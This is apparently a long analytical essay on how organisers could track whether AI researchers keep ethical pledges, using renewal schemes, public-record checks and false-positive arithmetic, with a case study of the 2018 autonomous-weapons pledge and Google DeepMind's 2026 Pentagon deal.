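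Nobody publishes what AI engineers work on the way Forbes publishes fortunes, so a tracker of researchers will depend much more on asking them. Nobody asks the signers of the Giving Pledge whether they still stand by it. The letter from Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024 without explanation, according to Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*. A year later Larry Ellison of Oracle announced that he was "amending" his commitment. Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, reports that Thiel, an investor, has been telling other signers to abandon the pledge. Readers of the list can't tell whether the people still on it stand by what they signed or haven't thought about it for years.

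### Four ways to renew a pledge

Organisers can decide in advance what a signer has to do to stay on the list. They have four main options, which differ in what it means when a signer doesn't reply.

| Form | What the signer does | What her silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal by default | Nothing, unless she wants to withdraw | The pledge still binds her, and nobody knows whether she remembers it |
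| Active renewal | Confirms at set intervals | The pledge still binds her, but the registry shows it as unconfirmed |
| Expiry unless renewed | Confirms at set intervals | The pledge lapses |
| Renewal after a trigger | Confirms when something happens, such as a change of job | Either nothing happened, or it did and she didn't mention it |

Renewal by default takes the least work and gives the longest list. Both the Giving Pledge and the 10% pledge use it. Its weakness is that old entries look like new ones, and Giving What We Can had a small version of this problem in its database. A member could enter a monthly donation once, and the dashboard would repeat the entry until she cancelled it. These repeated entries made up about 20% of the pledge donations on record for 2023 and 2024. Members who had only repeated entries were much less likely to answer surveys than other members who recorded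 donations, and Whitfield thinks some of them were very probably no longer giving as much as their records showed.

The organisation has since changed the rule, so a recurring entry now counts only if the member has verified it within the past 12 months. Members must therefore actively renew the record, though not the pledge itself. A very preliminary analysis suggests that applying the new rule to past years could lower the estimate of lifetime recorded donations by 20% or more. Some of the excluded donations were presumably real, made by members who ignored the prompt to verify them, but the size of the drop shows how much counting entries by default can inflate the total.

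With active renewal, a signer can't escape the pledge by ignoring her e-mail. The drawback is that the number of unconfirmed names grows, and the organisers have to explain them to journalists who would like to accuse those signers of betraying the pledge.

Expiry keeps the list accurate but can empty it quickly. Suppose nobody changes her mind, but one signer in five misses the confirmation e-mail each year. After five years, 33% of the signers are left if a single miss ends the pledge, and 87% if it takes two misses in a row, as in Joan's pledge. These figures assume that people miss e-mails at random, but somebody whose old work address has closed will miss all of them. A two-miss rule therefore seems much better than a one-miss rule, provided the organisers also try a second address before they let anyone lapse.

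Giving What We Can also offers a Trial Pledge, in which people give a share of their income for a limited time. About one in ten Trial Pledges led to a 10% pledge. This figure isn't a renewal rate, because the 10% pledge is a much bigger commitment and some people take another trial instead. Even so, organisers should probably expect that most researchers who sign for a year won't go on to sign for life.

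Expiry has another drawback for an AI pledge. An engineer considering a job on a weapons project can let her pledge expire in March and then start the job without breaking it. That may be acceptable, and it is certainly better than lying, but people who see her name in January should be able to tell that the pledge has only two months left. The registry could print an end date beside each name.

Renewal after a trigger looks like the best fit for AI, because a signer's work is most likely to change when they change jobs. But the tracker has to find out about the change. Joan didn't write to the registry when she joined the drone company, and a signer who has just taken a job she once swore off has good reason not to. A bounced e-mail can suggest that a signer has moved, which is one reason to collect a personal address as well as a work one, but a change of project inside the same company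 leaves no such hint.

For most AI pledges, the best arrangement is probably to have signers actively renew every year, with an end date in the text of the pledge and a question about job changes in each email. Signers should also be able to reply "I'd rather not answer." A signer who doesn't reply stays bound until the end date, and the tracker lists her as "unknown" until she does.

The e-mail should be short. Giving What We Can put the first question of each survey inside the message, where members could answer it with one click, and that question got far more answers than any other. In one survey, 42% of the people contacted answered it, and 62% of those went on to finish. An AI tracker could start with "Do you still stand by this pledge?" and then ask "Have you kept it since we last wrote?" It needs both questions because a signer can still stand by a pledge they haven't kept.

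### Do reminders and repeated promises work?

Organisers can use a yearly e-mail to collect information, and they may also hope that it helps signers keep their word. The evidence that it does is mixed.

Reminders seem to help people who already want to do something but forget. Dean Karlan and colleagues tested them on bank customers in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines who had opened accounts to save for a goal, and reported in 2016 that reminders raised the amount saved by about 6%. But people can also tire of reminders. In a 2018 study by Mette Trier Damgaard and Christina Gravert, reminders from a Danish charity increased donations but also made more people unsubscribe from its mailing list. Losing a signer this way is serious for a tracker, because she may have been keeping the pledge and can no longer report it.

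However, a researcher who works on weapons after promising not to has hardly forgotten her promise. A reminder would have to influence her by making the promise feel more pressing, and the best-known experiments on that idea have done badly.

In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. In their most striking result, a car insurer's customers apparently admitted to driving about 10% more miles when they signed first. Governments and companies took an interest. In 2020, the same researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect in larger experiments. The following year, the bloggers behind Data Colada published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

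In an earlier experiment by Nina Mazar and colleagues in 2008, students cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. A replication in 19 laboratories, published in 2018, found no such effect.

A fresh promise can still change what people do in the next few minutes, if the wording is right and the stakes are small. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) had more than 21,000 people play an online game in which they could cheat on their taxes for real money, after most of them had taken one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no clear effect. An engineer deciding whether to turn down a well-paid project eight months after clicking "yes" is in a very different position, because the promise is older and the stakes are higher.

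No experiment seems to have tested whether professionals who re-affirm a pledge every year keep it better than those who promise once. An organiser with a thousand signers could run one cheaply by writing to a random half every year and to the other half only in the third year, and then asking everyone the same questions. Signers who got the yearly e-mails would also know that somebody was watching, which may change their conduct by itself. Those who had already said "yes" twice might find it harder to admit a breach the third time, so the organiser would need some evidence besides signers' answers.

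## Checking signers against public records

Public records can supply some of that evidence. Psychologists have already used them to check a promise that thousands of other scientists made.

### The Elsevier boycott

In January 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote on his blog that he had been quietly boycotting Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, for years. He suggested a website where other researchers could join him publicly. *Mathematicians Take a Stand* (2012) explains that signers on the resulting site, the Cost of Knowledge, chose whether to give up publishing in Elsevier's journals, refereeing for them or editing them. Nearly 16,000 people had signed by 2016, and more than 80% of them had promised not to publish in its journals.

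In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) checked whether signers of the Elsevier boycott had kept their promise. The work was slow, so they covered only chemistry and psychology, with about 500 signers each. They compiled each signer's publications from Google Scholar, LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources. The boycott's website had recorded when most people signed, and Elsevier usually prints the date it received a manuscript, so the researchers could tell whether a paper was submitted before or after the signing. When they couldn't tell, they gave the signer the benefit of the doubt.

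The researchers found that 23% of signers had published with Elsevier after promising not to, and 37% had published only elsewhere. Another 19% had apparently published nothing since signing, so they also kept their promise, though perhaps without having to give anything up. The researchers could not identify the remaining 21%. Their headline breach rate of 38% counts only people who had published something (23 / (23 + 37)). Among all signers, the rate is between 23% and 44%, depending on how many of the unidentified people published with Elsevier.

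Heyman and colleagues warned against reading too much into the 38%. In 65% of cases in chemistry and 46% in psychology, the signer who broke the promise wasn't the first or last author, the positions that usually go to the people who choose the journal. A few people had written when they signed that they might not always get to choose. Others may not have known that Elsevier owned the journal *Cell*. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't see manuscripts that Elsevier had rejected, and they covered four years at most. A codebook could have settled beforehand whether a co-author who objected but was outvoted had broken the promise.

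The study also didn't compare signers with chemists and psychologists who hadn't signed, so the 38% figure doesn't show whether the promise did little or kept many signers away from a publisher they would otherwise have used. Even a high rate of kept promises wouldn't have shown that the boycott worked. *On the share of mathematics published by Elsevier and Springer* (2019) found that the two publishers' journals had grown much faster than other mathematics journals, although mathematicians had started the boycott.

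Heyman and colleagues tested only the promise about publishing. Refereeing leaves almost no public trace, because referees usually stay anonymous even to the authors they review. The publisher knows who they are, but has little reason to help anyone police a boycott against it. Some journals print a yearly list thanking their referees, but a signer missing from one list could have refereed for another journal. Editing is much easier to check, since journals print the names of their editors. A tracker could therefore check the promises about publishing and editing from public records, but would have to ask signers about refereeing.

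AI researchers made almost the same promise in 2018, when they pledged not to submit to, review for or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new subscription journal. *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (Retraction Watch, 2018) counted 2,160 signatures within three days. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (Price, 2018) quotes a *Science* report that put the number at about 3,000 by mid-May. The promise about submitting is unusually easy to check, at least for papers the journal accepted, because it only requires comparing the list of signers with the names on one journal's papers. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

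### Letting the public complain

The Pro-Truth Pledge, which a group of behavioural scientists launched in 2017, relies on other people to notice when a signer breaks it. Signers promise "earnest efforts" at 12 habits, such as checking facts before sharing them and retracting claims they can't verify. By December 2017, more than 4,700 people had signed, including over 300 public figures. *A Psychological Approach to Promoting Truth in Politics* (Tsipursky, Votta and Mulick, 2018) reports that about half of the early signers chose to appear in a public database.

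Public figures agree to a formal complaints procedure, which Pro-Truth Pledge's *How Are Pledge-Takers Held Accountable?* describes:

1. Anyone can report a public figure for spreading misinformation, but has to supply the evidence. Some volunteers also watch particular signers.
2. A volunteer contacts the signer privately and starts from the assumption that there may be an innocent explanation. If the signer retracts the statement, the organisers publish nothing.
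3. Otherwise a committee of volunteers asks for the signer's explanation. It can find a violation, find none, or decide that the evidence is insufficient.
4. A member of the central committee reviews any finding of a violation. If the reviewer agrees, the signer gets another chance to retract.
5. If the signer still refuses, the organisers list them online as "in contempt" of the pledge, alert the press, contact the signer's employer or similar organisations, and ask supporters to write in.

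There is no committee for signers who are private citizens. If one of them refuses to correct their behaviour, other signers are supposed to publicise what that person did, with evidence of their own earlier attempts to resolve it.

Much of this procedure would suit an AI pledge, especially the private contact and the second review. But complaints are a poor measure of how many people keep a pledge, because a famous signer with many enemies will attract more complaints than an unknown one who behaves worse. The organisers also say they get many frivolous complaints, and an AI pledge might attract even more, from rivals and former colleagues.

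Retraction is also less useful for AI pledges. A politician can delete a false post in a minute, but if Joan has spent a year training a munition to pick its targets, the most she can do is stop. Contacting employers would be worse. Joan's company already knows about the work because it assigned it to her, but it might hold it against her that she had once promised to refuse such work.

The pledge's founders ran two studies of whether it works. In the first, 24 signers rated their own behaviour on Facebook before and after signing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median score rose from 4 to 4.5 for posts on their own pages and from 3.5 to 4.5 for posts elsewhere. In each case, 17 of the 24 reported an improvement. People who have just promised to be more truthful have a reason to remember being less truthful before, and Tsipursky and colleagues acknowledge that the signers may have imagined the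 change. They also acknowledge that people who found the pledge useful were more likely to take part.

The second study used signers' posts instead of self-reports. With permission from 21 signers, researchers graded the first ten news-related posts each made starting four weeks after signing, and ten from the same period a year earlier. The average grade rose from 2.49 to 3.65, and every signer improved, according to Tsipursky's Patheos article *The Pro-Truth Pledge prompts truthful behavior, according to psychology studies*. This is better evidence, but the study still had no control group. Fake news became a major public worry in the year between the two sets of posts, so people who never signed might have improved too. Signers with embarrassing posts could also have refused permission.

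Tsipursky's article nevertheless says there is "no reason to believe" that participants would have improved without the pledge. The pledge's founders have a strong interest in that conclusion, and they also chose the scale and decided what counted as a good post. It would help if researchers with no stake in the pledge repeated the second study with a control group and graded the posts without knowing which came first. Another reason for outside checks is that Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues had accused Intentional Insights, the organisation behind the pledge, of exaggerating endorsements and failing to disclose paid support. Their report also listed some concerns that proved unfounded.

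### What the records show about AI researchers

A tracker of AI researchers has more to work with than Facebook posts, but each kind of record suits only some pledges.

| Record | Pledge it can help test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Not to publish in a certain journal, or not to do research on a certain subject | Unpublished work, and often what each author did |
| Patents | Not to develop a certain technology | Work that nobody patents, and recent applications, which usually stay secret for 18 months |
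| Employer pages and professional profiles | Not to work for a certain company, or to resign from one | What the signer does there |
| Funding statements and lists of grants | Not to take money from a certain source | Companies' internal budgets, and funding that authors leave out |
| Public code | Not to contribute to a certain project | Private code, and accounts under false names |

Public records are most useful for checking promises about where someone works or publishes, or whose money they take. A promise such as "I will not take military funding" is therefore easier to check than "I will not help to build dangerous systems", even if the second matters more to the signer.

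A missing record is weak evidence that a signer hid something. For example, *Adoption of the voluntary conflict of interest statement on PubMed* found that only 43% of the articles added in 2021 to PubMed, the main index of medical research, had a conflict of interest statement, up from 9% in 2016. A missing statement doesn't necessarily mean that researchers hid a conflict, since journals decide whether to send the statements to PubMed.

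Signers at frontier labs are even harder to check, because a lab controls nearly every record of what its staff do. It keeps its code in private repositories and decides which results to publish. Many of its engineers share a vague title such as "member of technical staff", whether they train models or test them for safety. Its technical reports can list hundreds of contributors. A signer could break a pledge there for three years, and the public record would show only that she had changed jobs. A tracker will catch more breaches by professors, who publish most of what they do, and by staff at companies that credit them openly.

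Public records are more useful for deciding what to ask signers than for proving that they broke a pledge. Suppose Joan replies to the yearly e-mail that she still works on crop spraying, and a new patent names her as an inventor of a guidance system. The patent may describe something harmless that her company also uses on farms, or she may have done the work before she signed. But the tracker can now ask her specifically about the guidance system.

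### Whose paper is it?

A paper or patent can count against a signer only if she is the person it names. Researchers who need to sort millions of papers by author often use OpenAlex, a free database whose software groups papers into author profiles. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, compared its profiles with lists of papers they had compiled for scholars in China, the United States and Europe. OpenAlex had split the work of 87 of the 900 Chinese scholars and 54 of the 900 Americans between two or more profiles. It also seemed to have trouble distinguishing people with the same name.

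A tracker will miss breaches when the software splits one person's papers across two profiles, and will report false ones when it merges two people's papers into one profile. Some merged profiles are easy to spot. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives the example of a profile with 19,030 publications, which would take one person 52 years at a paper a day. But a profile that includes just one paper about missiles by someone else looks normal.

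Records can also list the wrong employers. *OpenAlex* (2025) reports that profiles commonly list dozens of institutions, many of which the author has never been connected to. If a signer had promised not to work for arms manufacturers, a profile that wrongly listed one would look like evidence of a breach. Authors can ask OpenAlex for corrections, but only if they know about the mistake.

These errors are more common for people with Chinese names, because many different Chinese names look identical in the Latin letters used in English-language papers. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) tested software for matching such authors. When the software had their names in Chinese characters, it never treated two people as one, but with Latin letters its precision fell to 95.3%, so nearly one match in twenty was wrong. A careless tracker would therefore falsely accuse the many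 AI researchers with Chinese names more often than their colleagues. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking signers for an ORCID number and their name in its original script.

Careful matching can be quite accurate. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A hand check of 100 of them found that for 96, all the papers in their OpenAlex profile were certainly their own. That is good enough for studying a field, but at the same rate, about 40 of 1,000 signers would have files that might contain somebody else's work.

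### Eighty-eight suspects

Even a fairly accurate check against public records can flag more signers who kept their pledge than signers who broke it. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 signers have broken a pledge, and the check catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 40 people who broke the pledge and about 48 who kept it.

The check catches 40 of the 50 breaches, but it also flags 5% of the 950 signers who kept the pledge, or about 48 people. About 54% of the 88 or so suspects therefore did nothing wrong. Publishing their names would be indefensible, even though the check correctly clears 95% of the signers who kept the pledge.

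The problem is that far more people kept the pledge than broke it. If 38% of signers had broken it, as in the Elsevier study, the same check would flag 304 guilty people and 31 innocent ones, so only about 9% of the people flagged would be innocent. If just 1% had broken it, 86% of the people flagged would be innocent. A tracker should therefore put less trust in any single accusation when fewer signers break the pledge.

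Secrecy makes the check less reliable. If most breaches happen inside labs and the check catches only 20% of them, it finds 10 of the 50 but still flags the same 47.5 innocent people, so more than four in five of the people it flags are innocent.

A second check helps a lot and takes much less work than the first, because the tracker has to check only the 88 suspects. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will confirm 32 of the 40 real breaches and wrongly confirm only 5% of the 47.5 false ones, or about two people.

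The tracker then writes privately to everyone still under suspicion, with the evidence, and waits for a reply before publishing anything. Suppose three in four of the innocent clear themselves, and one in eight of the guilty falsely convince the tracker that they are innocent.

| Stage | Suspects who broke the pledge | Suspects who kept it | Share of suspects who kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
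| After an independent second check | 32 | 2.4 | 7% |
| After the right of reply | 28 | 0.6 | 2% |

Now about one accusation in fifty is false, but 22 of the 50 people who broke the pledge go undetected, compared with 10 after the first check. This seems a fair tradeoff for a tracker that names people. The Pro-Truth Pledge makes the same choice, citing the old legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

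The second check has to be independent, however, because two volunteers who look at the same faulty OpenAlex profile will probably make the same mistake. If the second check repeats half of the false flags, 24 of the 56 people still flagged (43%) will be innocent. The second volunteer should start from the original paper or patent, without seeing the first volunteer's conclusion. They should look for something besides the name that connects the document to the signer, such as an ORCID number or an old e-mail address.

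The right of reply works best against simple mistakes. Joan can clear up a case of mistaken identity in one line by saying that the missile paper is by another Joan, who lives in Ohio. It helps much less when an engineer has kept her promise but can't describe her project without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The tracker should record "unknown" if she says so and the evidence is at all doubtful, or if a signer hasn't answered after a month. If it publishes a verdict, it should print the signer's reply beside it and correct any mistakes as prominently as it made them.

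A tracker that only wants to know how many people broke the pledge doesn't need to accuse anyone. If it knows its error rates, for example from checking a random sample by hand, it can correct for them:

breach rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this gives (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 5%, the correct figure. Chance would move the result by up to about two points either way, and a mistake about the error rates could move it further. But the tracker could still publish a useful figure for the whole group with very little information about any particular person in it.

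### Searching with AI

Heyman and colleagues left out most of the boycott's signers because looking people up by hand took so long. AI models have made that kind of search cheap. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do a related task, searching the web to identify people from descriptions of their online activity, for $1 to $4 per person. At that price, a tracker could search for all 1,000 signers for at most $4,000, and newer models may well be cheaper.

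The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 people, misidentified 25, and gave no answer for most of the rest. About one in ten of their identifications was therefore wrong, even though the researchers thought these people were easier to identify than most. Tracking signers is easier in one respect, because their names are already known, but it still requires deciding which records belong to each signer.

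Results from banking look more encouraging at first. Banks search for bad press about their customers. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an AI agent to do this. For a group unlikely to be criminals, they chose researchers who published heavily at conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI. On a risk scale from 0 to 1, these researchers averaged 0.015 to 0.029, depending on the model. People under US sanctions averaged 0.73 to 0.86.

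A low average can hide a few serious mistakes. If one researcher in fifty scored 0.9 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.018. Prolific researchers are also easy to find online, while a junior engineer with a common name may not appear in the first ten search results, and the agent read only those. The agent also had to rate its confidence that a page described "a person named" so-and-so, which can be true of a page about the wrong person. Newer models would probably do better, but if a page gives only a name, no model can tell which person with that name it describes.

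Such mistakes can do serious harm. In a lawsuit filed in February 2026, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says that Google's AI-generated search summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. The radio station CKOM reported that a First Nation community near Halifax cancelled his concert after seeing the summary and later apologised publicly. A false AI-generated claim that an engineer had secretly worked on weapons could do similar damage, and would be harder to disprove because criminal convictions at least appear in court records.

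Because searches are cheap, trackers may also run them too often. If a monthly check flags 5% of innocent people, and its mistakes are independent from month to month, it will flag 46% of them at least once within a year. In practice many mistakes would repeat, so the figure would be lower. A tracker would still do better to search once a year and spend the savings on people to check the results, since asking the same model to recheck the same pages is not an independent check.

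Software can at least stop when a name is ambiguous. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects a notable person's public work, first checks whether the name could belong to several people. If it could, the tool prompts the user to choose, or stops if no one is there to answer. A tracker's software could do the same, and a volunteer could then write to the signer to ask which papers are hers.

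## One pledge followed up: autonomous weapons, 2018 to 2026

In July 2026 Alexander Turner, a researcher who had just left Google DeepMind, publicly argued that some of his most senior former colleagues appeared to be breaking a promise they made in 2018. This is probably the most serious attempt so far to hold named AI researchers to a pledge. Turner based his argument on a public list of signers, news reports and what he had seen inside the company, but his conclusion depends largely on what the word "support" means.

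### The promise

At an AI conference in Stockholm in July 2018, the Future of Life Institute launched its pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018) reported more than 2,400 individual signers at the launch. The institute later showed 5,218 signatures, but this count is slightly too high. Its list includes Marco Dorigo, a robotics researcher in Brussels, twice, and gives the name of one organisation as "founder", presumably because someone entered a job title in the wrong field.

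The first organisation on the Future of Life Institute's list is Google DeepMind, which was called DeepMind until Google merged it with another AI team in 2023. Its parent company, Google, isn't on the list. The individual signers include DeepMind's three co-founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Jeff Dean (who then led AI research at Google), Elon Musk, and dozens of Google and DeepMind engineers.

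Keeping the pledge was probably easy for Google's staff in 2018. More than 4,600 employees had petitioned the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for identifying objects in drone footage, and at least 13 had resigned, according to TechSpot. Google chose not to renew the contract, and that year it also published AI principles ruling out weapons designed mainly to injure people. A tracker who checked in 2019 would probably have recorded almost everyone at Google as keeping the pledge, though few of them would have had to turn down any work.

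### Google changes its rules

In February 2025 Google removed the language about avoiding weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which gave global competition for AI leadership as the reason, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The change didn't clearly break the pledge, since Google had never signed it and allowing weapons work isn't the same as doing it. But signers at Google could no longer rely on company policy to keep them out of that work.

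In January 2026 Hassabis told staff that he was comfortable with Google's position on national security work. According to TechSpot, he thought it reasonable for Google to help elected governments with work such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Neither is work on autonomous weapons, so a signer could say this and still keep the pledge.

Google had meanwhile entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It withdrew in February, after its entry was among the successful ones. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources.

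Later that month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use. The dispute also produced "We Will Not Be Divided". Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic* reports that on X, Dean backed Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and shared the seven-year-old open letter. A tracker could have recorded this as a dated reaffirmation. In March he signed the legal brief supporting Anthropic, although his own company had stayed publicly silent.

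Google signed its own deal on 27 April, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed amending its contract with the Pentagon. Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may use Google's AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". About 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal, but the leadership held firm, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with 2018. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

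### Turner's argument

Turner had spent months trying to prevent this. He organised a petition to Dean. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that over 100 employees urged Dean to refuse any deal that crossed basic lines on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Turner also had lunch with Dean and wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. He sent these to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff, but the staff never gave Turner their assessment. He resigned, left on 9 June, and on 15 July published a long account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He made the same case more briefly in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

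His argument about the pledge runs roughly like this:

1. Signers promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. Google's contract doesn't stop the Pentagon from using Gemini, Google's main AI model, in such weapons.
3. Signers who stay at Google DeepMind keep building Gemini.
4. So signers who stay are breaking their promise.

The claim about the contract is fairly strong. Press reports quote wording that the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but the reported terms also deny Google any right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. Turner called the wording "aspirational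 language with no legal restrictions". Even if the wording were binding, "appropriate" could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a commander approves a whole mission and the weapons then pick their own targets for hours.

Outsiders know the terms from leaks, and Bloomberg noted that many details were unclear. Permission in a contract also doesn't show that anyone has acted on it. Google's spokesman said the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. If the Pentagon has respected that wish, no Gemini-powered weapon of this kind exists, and the pledge's words about "use" don't yet apply. The words about "development" might, since the Pentagon could be testing one. Turner suspects that Gemini runs on isolated military servers, in which case Google itself may never find out.

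Some signers have clearly kept building Gemini. Dean was one of the model's leaders, and Hassabis ran the lab. But an engineer who signed in 2018 and now works on Google Maps isn't building Gemini, and a tracker can't tell whether a signer works on it from a list that gives only 2018 job titles.

### What counts as support

Even if every factual claim in the argument is right, the conclusion follows only if building a general product counts as supporting the weapons a customer may put it in. That depends on what "support" means, and the pledge doesn't define it.

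| What "support" means | Adapting Gemini to pick targets | Leading the Gemini project | Working on power grids at DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the weapon or its parts | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Building a product while knowing that an army may well put it in such weapons | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| Helping a company that supplies such an army | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The narrowest definition fits badly with the pledge's wording. Signers promised neither to "participate in" nor to "support" the development of these weapons. Working on a weapon is already participating, so "support" adds something only if it covers people less directly involved.

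The widest definition goes too far. It would put the lab's cooks in breach, along with people who work on saving electricity, and it is hard to believe that the thousands of people who signed a short text about autonomous weapons all meant to promise that much. Some people do hold themselves to that standard. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had started there on power grids, resigned in October 2026 because she could no longer work for a company with such contracts.

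Turner takes a middle position. He argues that Google is building the best AI it can for a military that wants autonomous weapons, after giving up the right to restrict how that military uses it. The drone contest makes this more plausible, because a model like Gemini could turn spoken orders into instructions for a swarm. Turner says that Google is still responsible even if nobody there knows what the Pentagon will do with the model. Dina, the chemist in the invented codebook, was similarly uninformed, but she is easier to excuse because she had no say in whether her client told her anything, while Google agreed to its terms.

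Turner probably has the better reading for the people who lead Gemini, but that isn't enough for a tracker to record a breach. "May well" is a judgment about probability, on which reasonable people will differ, and nobody settled the definition before signing. A signer who honestly took "support" to mean helping with a weapons project hasn't lied by staying. Turner also hedged, writing in the shorter account that the contract and the 2025 change of principles "appear to violate" the pledge.

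If the government asks Google to loosen Gemini's safety filters so that it will help to select targets, a signer who makes the change knowing its purpose would be close to breaking the pledge on any definition. The request would probably be classified, though, so no outsider would hear of it.

### Hassabis's defence and the case for staying

In an interview before the classified deal, Hassabis defended Google's change of policy. He said "nothing's changed about our principles", because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He also argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that AI companies needed to work with governments.

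Turner rightly replies that something had changed, because Google had named things it would not do and then deleted them. Hassabis may still be right that the new policy is better, and many thoughtful people think democracies need AI in their armed forces. But someone who has promised not to do something doesn't keep the promise by arguing that it is worth doing. Such an argument is, if anything, a good reason to withdraw from the pledge.

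Another defence is that a signer who stays can steer the company. Turner replies, "What steering?" Hassabis was present for each of these contracts, yet the classified deal contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. Turner asks when influence would produce such a concession if it couldn't here.

The challenge is fair, but the evidence is more mixed than Turner allows. Google dropped out of the drone contest after an ethics review, so someone inside apparently had some influence. Turner also infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign. That inference is shaky, because the Pentagon was demanding "all lawful use" from every supplier and, as Turner concedes, would have refused the terms he proposed. Google could have walked away, as he says, but Dean might have threatened to resign without persuading the company to do so, and the contract would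 not show it.

Influence mostly bears on whether staying was wise, because the pledge contains no exception for people who do more good from inside. It matters to the promise itself only through the definition of "support", since it would be odd to say that someone supports these weapons if she spends her days blocking them. A signer who wanted to make this argument would need to point to something she had blocked.

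### Explain, renounce or leave

Turner thinks a signer at Google has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that she no longer stands by it and why, or quit. He rules out keeping the prestige of having signed while saying nothing.

Explaining is the easiest option and would help a tracker most. A signer could write, "I understood the pledge to cover work on weapons. I don't do any, and I've told my manager that I won't." Readers might find this too convenient, but they would know what she thinks she promised, and a tracker could check her later conduct against it. A serving executive has less freedom, because anything he wrote about the pledge would also be a comment on his employer's largest and most easily offended customer.

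Renouncing the pledge is also honest, but the Future of Life Institute's page doesn't explain how to do it. The page has a form for adding a name and an invitation to contact the institute with questions. If Turner's reading is right, renouncing the pledge in May 2026 wouldn't excuse a signer's work on Gemini since the deal.

Quitting requires the largest sacrifice, but it doesn't settle whether a signer has kept the pledge. Eight companies had made agreements with the Pentagon by 1 May, so a signer who left Google for a better-paid job at OpenAI would be in much the same position. Turner avoided this by turning down interest from OpenAI, and was unemployed when he published.

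He leaves out the option of moving to other work in the same company, which would suit many engineers, though the head of the lab would have nowhere to transfer to. An engineer who transferred from Gemini to weather forecasting would keep the pledge under all but the widest definition of "support", and would also keep her salary and visa.

Turner is also a little hard on signers who stayed silent. The pledge never asked them to report, and most had probably never heard from anyone about it. Dean may even have explained himself to Turner over lunch, but Turner has chosen not to reveal the details of their conversation.

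### Dean leaves

On 5 August 2026, three weeks after Turner's essay, Dean announced that he was leaving Google after 27 years. Turner added a note to the essay, stating in its heading that Dean had honoured his pledge. He also wrote that no public information indicated Dean had left because of the Pentagon deal.

Public reporting suggests other reasons for Dean's departure. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean and several colleagues were starting a company and that Google would invest in it. Dean said that Google's chief executive had tried over several meetings to keep them, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Many others were leaving at the time. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) about rivals offering large sums in cash, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in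 companies about to go public. The Pentagon deal may still have been one of Dean's reasons, but his departure can be explained without it.

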